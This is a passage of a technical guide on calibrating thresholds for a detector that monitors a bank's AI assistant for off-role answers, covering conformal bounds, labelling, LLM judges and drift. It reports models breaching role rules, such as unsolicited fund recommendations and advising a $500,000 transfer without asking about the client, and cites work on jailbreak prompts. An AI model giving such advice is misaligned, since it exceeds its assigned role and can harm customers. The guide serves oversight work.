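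However, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, and the bank has only one. If that set contains unusually few high-scoring responses, the threshold will be too low until the bank replaces it. If no scores are tied, the false positive rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is the target times n + 1, rounded down. Here that is Beta(10, 991), so the false positive rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of them.

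The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(n × target), so halving it takes four times as many responses. With 10,000 calibration responses, the 95% range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. With fewer than 99, the rule can't flag anything at a 1% target, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1).

A bank that wants to be fairly sure its false positive rate stays below 1% can choose a higher threshold. Using the sixth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores instead of the tenth-highest lowers the chance that the rate exceeds 1% from about 46% to about 7%.

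Bates and colleagues also prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values of this kind keeps the share of flags that are false alarms, on average, at or below a chosen limit q, without needing any off-role examples. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m responses from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k responses with the smallest p-values.

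This guarantee would be hard for the bank to use. With 1,000 calibration responses, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. With 100,000 responses a day and q set to 50%, the procedure therefore flags either at least 200 responses or none. With q at 10%, it flags either at least 1,000 or none. If 0.5% of the traffic is off-role, that minimum is twice the number of off-role responses. The bank would need a much larger calibration set. The proof also requires in-role responses to be independent of one another, and responses from the same conversation aren't.

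Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for the simple percentile too, because the calibration set has to resemble a random sample of all in-role traffic, including refusals, one-line replies and every language that customers use. With Mahalanobis distance added, Feng and colleagues' 1% threshold flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee doesn't cover recall, because the rule never uses the scores of off-role responses. In the bank's plots by kind of failure, a threshold of 0.4 flagged 60% of the answers on other subjects but only 3% of the investment advice. The false alarm guarantee would be the same if every breach were investment advice.

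The bank can learn a little more by comparing live traffic with the calibration set. If 1% of calibration responses and 3% of live responses score above the threshold, then, sampling error aside, at least 2% of live responses must be of a kind the calibration set doesn't represent. The cause could be a rise in off-role responses or just customers asking about a new card.

### Clean data takes labelling

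Somebody has to read a calibration set to know that it contains only in-role responses. An operator who uses raw traffic without reading it will include some off-role responses. Darrin and colleagues allowed for such outliers by requiring only that at least 80% of ordinary inputs pass, which accepts a false positive rate of up to 20%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how contamination affects the percentile rule. They used one collection of images as the ordinary data and six others as sources of outliers, added known shares of outliers to the calibration data, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives their false positive rates for a 1% target.

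| Method | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the contaminated set as it is | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remove the highest scores, unread | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Label the 50 highest scores and remove the outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Contamination raised the threshold because outliers had many of the highest scores in the calibration set. The higher threshold reduced the false positive rate but made the detector miss more outliers. With a clean calibration set, the detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers as it did at 5% contamination.

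Removing the highest-scoring items without reading them lowered the threshold too far, even though the researchers removed exactly as many items as there were outliers. This happened because some of the removed items were ordinary ones.

Labelling the 50 highest-scoring items undid most of the harm from contamination. At 5% contamination, the detector then caught 79% more outliers, compared with 96% more for a perfectly clean set. When the researchers instead labelled 50 random items and kept only the ordinary ones, the detector caught nothing at a 1% target, because the resulting set was too small to produce a p-value that low.

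Unlike these outliers, the bank's fund recommendations score about the same as ordinary answers or lower. If a calibration set of 1,000 responses contained 50 low-scoring recommendations, none would be among the ten highest scores. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring responses wouldn't find them, but they would raise the false positive rate only slightly, to about 10/951, or 1.05%.

### A 1% false positive rate on a day's traffic

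Suppose the bank's percentile rule achieves its intended false positive rate of 1% and has a recall of 45%, close to the best average Feng and colleagues achieved at that false positive rate. The bank's assistant writes 100,000 responses a day, of which 0.5% are off-role.

The detector catches 45% of the 500 off-role responses, or 225. It also flags 1% of the 99,500 in-role responses, or 995. Only 225 of the 1,220 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 18%. At two minutes per flag, staff would need about 41 hours a day to review them, and the detector would still miss 275 off-role responses.

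For a recall of R and a false positive rate of F, the general formula is

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

The next table keeps the detector and threshold fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 23 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 225 | 995 | 18% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 950 | 70% |

The total number of flags barely changes between the first two rows, although the number of off-role responses grows tenfold, so the bank can't judge precision from the number of flags. Published precision figures don't help either, because many tests use equal numbers of good and bad examples, and this detector's precision would be 98% in such a test.

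A precision of 18% may still be acceptable. If a false alarm takes two minutes of staff time and a miss could lead to a compensation claim against the bank, 225 catches could justify 995 false alarms. The bank saves money if a miss costs more than 4.4 times as much as a false alarm.

That calculation compares using the detector with not using one, and doesn't show that 1% is the best rate. The responses just above the threshold are usually less likely to be off-role than the average flagged response, so raising the threshold may save money even when the detector as a whole is worth running. To find out whether it would, the bank needs the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which requires examples of both on-role and off-role responses.

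### How arbitrary the choice is

A threshold of 0.75 copied from another tool's documentation can fairly be called arbitrary. The bank would not know the threshold's false positive rate or recall, and a different embedder could change both completely.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores of clean in-role responses is less arbitrary. The bank chooses a false positive rate and gets roughly that rate, with a margin of error it can calculate. It can also base the rate on how many flags staff can review. If they can review 400 a day, a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 false alarms and leave room for 100 correct flags.

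But that reason comes from the staff budget, and it would apply equally to a detector that caught nothing. Moving from 0.3% to 1% would add about 700 false alarms a day. Without labelled off-role responses, the bank can't tell whether the change would also catch 200 more breaches or none.

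## Calibrating the threshold with labelled responses

The likelihood-ratio rule requires scores for both off-role and in-role responses, so someone has to label the responses. With enough correct labels, choosing a threshold takes little arithmetic. Getting the labels is harder, because off-role responses are rare and people don't always agree on which ones they are.

### The procedure

1. Write a rule for deciding whether a response is off-role.
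2. Draw a random sample of real responses, recording how likely each one was to enter the sample.
3. Label the sample without looking at the scores, since a high score could sway a doubtful case.
4. Estimate recall and the false positive rate at each candidate threshold.
5. Choose a threshold by the cost of errors, or by how many flags staff can review.
6. Measure both rates again on labelled responses that played no part in the choice.

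The recall and false positive rates below are invented examples of what the bank might get from step 4. The other columns assume 100,000 responses a day, 500 of them off-role. The last three give the weighted daily total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, 20 or 50.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a day | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 |
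|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.2% | 349 | 3,699 | 7,199 | 17,699 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 1% | 1,220 | 3,745 | 6,495 | 14,745 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 4% | 4,280 | 5,980 | 7,980 | 13,980 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 12% | 12,315 | 13,190 | 14,440 | 18,190 |

The best threshold is 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on how serious a miss is. If staff can review only 400 flags a day, 0.5 is the only one of the three they can use, and the bank then knows that it will miss 70% of off-role responses.

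It may decide that this is too many and drop the score. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends rejecting a detector if its recall is too low at the target false positive rate. In its tests, a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8% but lowered recall by 6.3 points. With GPT-4o, the same method lowered recall unacceptably until the researchers averaged three runs.

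The last step is necessary because the threshold that looks best on one sample is partly the one that luck favoured there.

### Writing the labelling rule

A system prompt is usually too vague to label responses from. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models kept to five roles, including a tutor and a financial adviser. It gave each role four principles and described a clear breach, a partial deviation and full adherence for each principle. Under the tutor's principle of academic integrity, giving a complete solution is a clear breach and giving hints is adherence.

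The bank could write its rule on investment advice the same way. Recommending a product or telling a customer how to divide their savings would be a clear breach. Describing funds in a way that steers the customer towards one would be a partial deviation. The bank should decide before labelling starts whether partial deviations count as off-role, because this choice affects the prevalence, the recall and probably the best threshold.

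Even with written descriptions, two of Ghate and colleagues' annotators gave the same rating only 77% of the time. They agreed 91% of the time on whether a response was a clear breach, but some of that agreement came from responses that were obviously not breaches.

People also overlook breaches. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering assistant in commercial use and had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. If the bank has only one person read each response, some off-role responses will be labelled in-role, and any of these that the detector flags will be counted as false alarms. Having a second person read every flagged response would catch many of these mistakes,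 but not the breaches that both the detector and the first reader missed.

### How many labels it takes

At 0.5% prevalence, the bank has to label about 10,000 random responses to find 50 off-role ones. At two minutes each, this takes about 330 hours. If the detector flags 40 of the 50, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The false positive rate is much easier to estimate, because the same sample contains about 9,950 in-role responses. At a rate of 1%, the margin is only 0.2 points.

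The margin of error is wider for any single kind of breach. If 10 of the 50 off-role examples are investment advice and the detector catches five, its recall on them is 50%, give or take about 30 points. The final check also needs separate off-role examples. Splitting the 50 in half leaves a margin of about 16 points on each half, so only a large error would show.

These formulas treat the responses as independent, but off-role responses tend to come in runs within a conversation. The bank can sample one response per conversation, or compute the margin by repeatedly resampling whole conversations.

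### Sampling more heavily at high scores

If the score works, off-role responses are more common among high-scoring responses, so the bank can find them faster by labelling more of those. It then has to weight each label by the number of responses that label represents. Suppose the bank divides a day's traffic into three bands by score and labels 500 responses from each (these counts are also invented).

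| Band | Responses | Labelled | Off-role found | Weight | Estimated off-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 500 | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| Lowest scores | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 | 180 |

The 1,500 labelled responses include 111 that are off-role. A random sample of the same size would contain about eight. If the threshold flags exactly the highest band, the estimated recall is 200/560, or 36%. Without the weights, the bank would overestimate recall as 100/111, or 90%.

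The weighted estimate is unstable, though, because the one off-role response in the lowest band stands for 180. If the sample had contained no off-role responses from that band, the estimated recall would be 53%, and with two it would be 27%. With these numbers, the bank would estimate recall most precisely by using about two thirds of its labels on the lowest band, although nearly all of those responses will be in-role. Sampling at high scores is a good way to collect off-role examples, but the bank still needs to look for the ones that score low.

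The bank should label a small random sample of unflagged responses as well as the flagged ones that staff already read. Labelling only flagged responses gives a good estimate of precision but no estimate of recall. Every off-role response the bank knew about would be one the detector had caught, so recall would appear to be 100%. If fund recommendations score below the threshold, none would enter the labelled data, and retuning the threshold on that data couldn't fix the problem.

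### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge can label 10,000 responses much faster than staff can. Recent evidence on whether its labels match people's is fairly encouraging for explicit rules. In Ghate and colleagues' study of 80 conversations with simulated users, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating as a human annotator 76.1% of the time, almost as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The table shows the judge's agreement with people by role.

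| Role | Any deviation | Clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Tutor | 83.0% | 86.8% |
| Web agent for office work | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Villain in a game | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Job interviewer | 60.5% | 89.8% |

The financial adviser is the closest of these to the bank's assistant, and it has the highest agreement on clear breaches. However, Ghate and colleagues report percentage agreement instead of Cohen's kappa, because most ratings were full adherence, which dominates kappa's correction for chance. When breaches are rare, percentage agreement can favour a judge that misses them all. At 0.5% prevalence, a judge that never flags anything agrees with perfect labels 99.5% of the time, while one with 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate agrees only 97% of the time. The bank should therefore measure a judge's recall and false positive rate separately.

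In 13 cases, the judge mistakenly reported a clear breach when the annotators agreed that there was none. In 10 of them, the assistant had breached the same principle earlier in the conversation, and the judge attributed that breach to a later response. This hardly matters for counting bad conversations, but it would give the bank wrong labels for individual responses. The judge's prompt should mark which response to rate, and staff should check whether the judge rates only that response.

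Agreement is lower where the question is less clear. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with one human annotator on 50 items per task. Kappa was 0.44 for how well responses followed role-specific instructions, but 0.12 on another task, partly because several responses were often equally acceptable. *PersonaEval* (2025) concluded that models weren't yet good enough to judge role-play, and found that reasoning ability helped more than training on roles. Today's models reason much better than those of 2025, so that conclusion may be out of date.

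A judge can also record a breach that the operator never sees. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' ordering system scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation, but it wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart, and the judge recorded 113 of them under brand voice because no category fitted. The notes did not affect the system's pass-or-fail verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. In an earlier batch, all 100 conversations passed, although people found 23 defects. The bank's judge needs a category for each part of the role, and somebody has to check that its verdicts reach the reviewers.

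For some rules, a program can do the labelling. Ghate and colleagues checked the web agent's breaches against the customer records it had changed. The judge's labels closely matched this check on three of the four principles (kappa of 0.86 to 0.89). The bank could use a program to search for responses that ask for a PIN.

### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose the judge flags 3.4% of the bank's traffic. From a sample that staff have labelled, the bank knows that the judge has a recall R of 90% and a false positive rate F of 3%. If π is the true prevalence, the share of responses that the judge flags is

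p = πR + (1 − π)F

and solving for π gives

π = (p − F) / (R − F) = (0.034 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.0046

The true prevalence is therefore about 0.5%, and nearly nine tenths of the judge's flags are false alarms. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a formula for its uncertainty. If the judge reads n responses, and people have labelled m₀ in-role and m₁ off-role responses to measure its errors, the variance of the estimate is approximately

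[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)²

With n = 100,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 50, the 95% margin is about 1.2 points, so the prevalence could be from 0 to 1.7%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the judge's false positive rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 3%, the corrected prevalence would double to about 1%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels to minimise the variance. Here that would mean labelling more than 100 in-role responses for every off-role one.

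A real judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had almost the same error rates. It classified 61 of 70 positive pairs and 91 of 94 negative pairs correctly. Three errors in 94 negative pairs are consistent with a false positive rate of about 1% to 9%. That range is far too wide for estimating a prevalence of 0.5%, although it would be narrow enough for a much more common event.

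Labelling more responses makes the corrected judge more precise, but also less necessary. With 10,000 in-role labels, its margin falls to about 0.4 points. But if those labels come from a random sample of traffic, the bank can count the off-role responses in the sample directly, which at this prevalence gives a smaller margin of 0.14 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking R − F before trusting a correction, because the estimate becomes unstable when the difference is small. The bank's judge passes this check easily, at 0.87, so the check isn't sufficient when the event is rare. Fiedler also finds that a method called PPI++ is generally more stable. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

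π = share off-role in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all traffic − its flag rate on the sample)

The method sets λ to minimize the variance, so a weak judge gets little weight. For the bank, I expect a variance reduction of about a tenth, based on the usual variance formula, which makes the judge's 100,000 verdicts equivalent to a little over 1,000 extra human labels.

PPI++ needs a labelled sample that resembles the traffic, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased when it doesn't. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the sample and the traffic have different mixes of in-role and off-role responses, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the bank changes its model. On biology questions, one judge in Fiedler's study had an R − F of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B.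 If a judge flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, no correction can recover the true rate.

The judge is much more useful for finding off-role examples than for counting them. About 13% of the responses it flags are off-role, so staff would need to read about 380 flagged responses to find 50 off-role ones, instead of 10,000 random responses. As when it samples high-scoring responses, the bank also has to sample responses the judge passed and weight the labels.

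### Synthetic off-role examples

A bank that hasn't launched its assistant has no traffic to label, but it can have a language model write examples. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user's request, half on-topic and half off-topic. They used a small part of these to train two classifiers to detect off-topic requests. One is a cross-encoder, which reads the prompt and request together, and the other embeds them separately before comparing them. The table gives results on 17,201 synthetic pairs. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic pairs.

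| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| Trained classifier on separate embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 4.0% |
| Cosine between prompt and request | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.3% |

At a false positive rate of about 1%, the trained cross-encoder caught 99% of off-topic requests and cosine similarity caught 42%. The baselines were weak because one compared requests with the system prompt and the other had only six examples. A bank with two thousand approved answers could expect better results from a distance score. The trained classifiers also had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of synthetic text used in the test. They did about as well on pairs written by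 Gemini, Claude and Llama models, but their AUROCs fell to 0.80 and 0.92 on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts from outside the project.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 on the predicted probability. Those probabilities are based on half of all requests being off-topic. If only 0.5% are, a request with a prediction of 0.5 has a 0.5% chance of being off-topic, and one with a prediction of 0.99 has a chance of about 33%. An operator should therefore not read the threshold as the chance that a flagged request is off-topic.

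Later work has tried to make synthetic examples more realistic. *Backprompting* (2025) generates production-like data for a detector of health advice. In *Fence* (2026), Lakara, Shi and Silavong built an off-topic detector for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about cash management. One model wrote off-topic queries, a second tried to distinguish them from real ones, and its explanations helped improve the first model's prompt. The researchers then trained a small model on 250 real and 250 synthetic queries.

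They tested it on 154 safe and 46 off-topic queries, all real and labelled by people. Its accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% that a detector would get by passing everything. Its macro F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.66. These figures imply that it caught a little under half of the off-topic queries and flagged about 15% of the safe ones. GPT-5.2 did worse, with a macro F1 of 0.45, although another model had written its prompt and a better prompt might have helped. The test is small and differs from Chua and colleagues' in several ways, but the drop from near-perfect results on synthetic data is large enough that the bank shouldn't set a threshold from synthetic examples alone.

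Both projects classify requests. To get synthetic off-role responses, the bank can simulate difficult customers and let its own assistant answer them, as Ghate and colleagues did. In their tests, Qwen3-32B clearly breached the financial adviser's duty to clients in 37% of conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 9%. In one case, the model told a client to move $500,000 into a savings account without asking about the client's circumstances. Responses collected this way have the assistant's real style, but their frequency depends on the simulated customers, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

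### Bounding misses instead of false alarms

Conformal calibration can also limit the miss rate if the bank calibrates on off-role examples instead of in-role ones. With n off-role examples and a target miss rate of ε, the bank sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down, and flags any response that scores at or above it. If a new off-role response is exchangeable with the examples, the chance of missing it is at most k/(n + 1).

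With 50 examples and a target of 10%, k is 5 and the chance of a miss is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. A 10% target needs at least nine examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) develops a version of this method for robot warning systems, where unsafe examples are difficult to collect. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the same idea to detect false answers from language models, calibrating only on answers known to be false.

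As with the false alarm guarantee, the 9.8% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 50, the miss rate could easily be from 3% to 19%, and it exceeds 10% about 43% of the time. Using the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest reduces the chance of exceeding 10% to about 3%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, a general method for choosing the rank this way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests this stricter guarantee when a single failure would be serious and there are enough examples to support it.

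Neither version limits false alarms. Sinha's detector met its target of catching about 95% of ChatGPT's errors by flagging every correct answer as well. In the bank's earlier plots, a threshold that caught 75% of investment advice also flagged 70% of in-role responses, so a threshold that missed at most 10% of the advice would flag even more in-role responses.

The guarantee also applies only to off-role responses as a whole. If 10 of the 50 examples are fund recommendations, the four examples that score below the threshold could all be fund recommendations, and the bank would be missing 40% of that kind. To limit misses for each kind, the bank can calculate a threshold for each and use the lowest. The examples must also come from a random sample. If the bank found them mainly among high-scoring responses, the threshold will be too high unless the bank corrects for the sampling.

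### Training a classifier instead

The bank could also use the labels to train a classifier on the same embeddings. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the distance score already ranks the breaches that matter. If its AUROC for investment advice is 0.55, more labels will only help the bank measure more precisely how badly a threshold performs, so it should use them to train a classifier instead. If the AUROC is 0.98, tuning the threshold is probably enough.

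The number of off-role examples matters too. In 1,024 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 responses perfectly, even if their labels are random, so perfect results on the training data don't show that it will work on new responses. The bank has to limit the size of the classifier's weights, as is standard, and test it on responses it hasn't seen. One way is to train on four fifths of the examples, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every example has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.

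With very few examples, a simpler method can work better because it uses more of them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) built a warning system for a quadcopter from 25 unsafe flights. Its nearest-neighbour method used all 25 both to build the score and to set the threshold, while the trained classifiers had to hold back 10 for calibration. Comparing each flight with safe examples as well as unsafe ones produced fewer false alarms at the same guaranteed miss rate. The bank could similarly compare each response with both its approved answers and known fund recommendations, much as Nautilus Compass does with its anchors.

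A classifier may miss kinds of breach it wasn't trained on, as Feng and colleagues found, so the bank may want to keep using the distance score as well. Each then needs its own threshold, and the bank will get false alarms from both.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses labels in another way, to find a single direction that separates two kinds of behaviour. The researchers asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model gave 1,200 responses per role, and an LLM judge labelled whether it was playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations over each set of responses, then subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the model's default assistant manner. A response's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how assistant-like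 the model is at that point.

To see how conversations moved along the axis, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. Responses drifted in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in those about coding and writing, so length alone didn't explain the drift. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. A bank that sees its scores rise late in a conversation should therefore check whether the customer has changed the subject.

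After a model had played a role for one turn, its position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered harmful requests in the next turn. However, distance alone couldn't separate harmless roles from dangerous ones. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

The researchers used a cut-off on the axis to intervene, not to flag responses. When an activation falls below the cut-off, their method raises it to that value. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of positions from 912,000 responses, and measured how each affected harmful responses and scores on four tests of ability. The 25th percentile gave the best balance. With the best settings, harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60% without a loss of ability, although Anthropic's summary puts the reduction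 at roughly 50%. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings on the same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

A percentile is just as arbitrary here as in a distance detector, and the 25th would mean something else with a different set of roles. The choice is justified because the researchers compared the outcomes of several cut-offs. The bank can do the same with its own candidate thresholds once it has labels.

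The axis probably wouldn't detect the fund recommendation, because consultants and analysts are at the assistant's end of it. But the bank could compute a direction the same way from its own labelled responses, by subtracting the average embedding of approved answers about savings from the average embedding of known fund recommendations. A response's position along that direction would be a new score, which the bank could test and calibrate like any other.

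## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

A threshold fits the embedder, assistant and customers the bank had when it collected its calibration set. When any of these changes, the scores move, and the same threshold gives a different false positive rate and recall. The bank makes some of these changes itself, but others come without notice. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026) monitored software that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and report that updates to such products are often unannounced. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites earlier work that found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed substantially while its version name stayed the same.

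### What makes a threshold go stale

| Change | How it shows in the scores | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| New embedder | Every score moves at once, and the order of responses changes | Reference vectors, any fitted covariance, threshold |
| New model or system prompt | A step on the day of the change, across most topics | Calibration set and off-role examples from the new assistant, then the threshold |
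| New product | A group of high scores on one subject | Add approved answers about the product, then reset the threshold |
| New language | High scores for almost everything in that language | Add approved answers in that language, then check its false positive rate |
| Longer answers | Scores rise or fall with length, depending on the embedder and scoring rule | Threshold for each length band |
| Seasonal traffic | Flags rise on a few topics and later fall back | Weights on the calibration set |

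When a new product or language causes false alarms, fixing them usually takes little work. Feng and colleagues removed most of their false alarms on harmless Swahili with only 20 Swahili examples. A new automatic notice can also cause false alarms, as Wang found with messages that coding tools insert.

The bank can adjust the threshold for seasonal changes in traffic without new labels. Suppose 8% of in-role answers about using cards abroad score above the threshold, compared with 0.86% of other in-role answers. In March, 2% of answers are about travel, and the overall false positive rate is 1%. In July, 10% are about travel, and the rate rises to about 1.6%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The bank can find July's threshold by multiplying the weight of each travel answer in the calibration set by five and slightly reducing the weight of all other answers.

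Replacing the model is the hardest change to handle because the off-role responses change too. If the new model words its fund recommendations differently, recall measured on the old model's recommendations no longer applies. The bank can put the same few hundred questions, including plenty about savings, to both models and label the new model's answers.

A sudden shift in the scores also doesn't mean the new model is worse. In the hospital Zhou and colleagues studied, an update made the drafts more concise and changed their structure, and many doctors said the notes had improved.

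A detector may stop working without an obvious change in its average score. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. This supports their advice to check a classifier on labelled examples at every model update. However, the noise was artificial and more than half as long as the embedding, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a real update would do.

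### Changing the embedder

A threshold doesn't carry over to a new embedder, even one from the same company. In *Embeddings similarity threshold*, five words, including "apple" and "Jamaica," had an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and about 0.43 with its successors.

Shifting every score by a constant doesn't correct for a change of embedder. In *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, the operator of a tutoring chatbot reports that the new scores were lower and in a different order. Both embedders return 1,536 numbers by default, so software will compare a new vector with an old one without an error message, even though the result is meaningless.

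An adapter is a small learned function that maps new vectors into the old space, which avoids re-embedding the stored texts. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested adapters on searches of a million texts. Searching old vectors with new queries achieved 59% to 72% of the new embedder's recall without an adapter and 95% to 99% with one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because an adapter is useful only if it beats the old embedder. In one of their upgrades, the old embedder had 94.7% of the new one's recall, and the best adapter had 64%. Adapters beat the old embedder only when the old and new embedders came from the same family, and then by a negligible margin.

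Zhao and colleagues worked with up to 8.8 million passages, where re-embedding is expensive. The bank has a few thousand texts, which it can re-embed in minutes, so it has no use for an adapter. When geco1235, in *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, asked on Google's developer forum whether new versions keep the old vector space, the reply was to re-embed everything. The bank can do the change in this order:

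1. Re-embed the reference set, the calibration set and the labelled test set, and refit any mean or covariance. This requires the original texts, so the bank has to keep them as well as the vectors.
2. Run both detectors on live traffic for a week or two, but act only on the old one's flags.
3. Set the new threshold afresh from the calibration set, without converting the old number.
4. Compare both detectors on the labelled test set, separately for each kind of failure and each language.
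5. Read a sample of the live responses that only one detector flagged, then switch.

The comparison in step 4 depends on the responses where the detectors disagree. Suppose that, of 50 off-role responses, the new detector catches seven that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught. Recall has risen by eight percentage points, but two equally good detectors would split ten disagreements seven to three or more unevenly by chance about a third of the time.

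Privacy rules may prevent the bank from keeping customers' texts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors structured descriptions of the texts instead, in an application with hundreds of millions of users. Such descriptions can reveal a change in traffic, but the bank can't re-embed them in place of the original answers. For that, it would need a small set of texts it has permission to keep.

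### One threshold or many

A single threshold can meet the target false positive rate overall but miss it in every group. Suppose 90% of in-role responses are in English and the rest are in Polish. If the detector flags 0.3% of the English responses and 7.3% of the Polish ones, the overall rate is 1%. Separate thresholds would fix this, but each needs its own data. The table assumes 1,000 in-role responses per group for a 1% false positive rate, and 50 off-role responses per group for measuring recall, at an off-role prevalence of 0.5%.

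| Separate threshold for each | Groups | In-role responses needed | Random responses to read for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Language | 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Topic | 40 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

Each role needs its own threshold, however much work that takes, because advice that is off-role for a support assistant may be a mortgage assistant's whole job. Separate thresholds for different languages are worth having if their in-role scores clearly differ. Forty topic-specific thresholds are too many for most operators to maintain.

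An option that needs less data is to subtract the group's average in-role score from each score, divide by the group's standard deviation, and apply one threshold to the results. A hundred or so responses per group are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation roughly. This works only if the high scores are spread out in much the same way in every group.

The best evidence against a single similarity cut-off comes from semantic caching, which saves computation by reusing an earlier prompt's answer when a new prompt is similar enough. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) examined 45,000 such prompts in *vCache*. The similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and the best cut-off varied widely from one stored prompt to another.

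Their system, vCache, therefore learns a separate curve for each stored prompt. If s is the similarity of a new prompt, the estimated chance that the stored answer is right is

P(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

where t and γ set the curve's position and steepness. To keep the error rate below δ, vCache runs the model anyway with a probability of at least

[(1 − δ) − P(s)] / [1 − P(s)]

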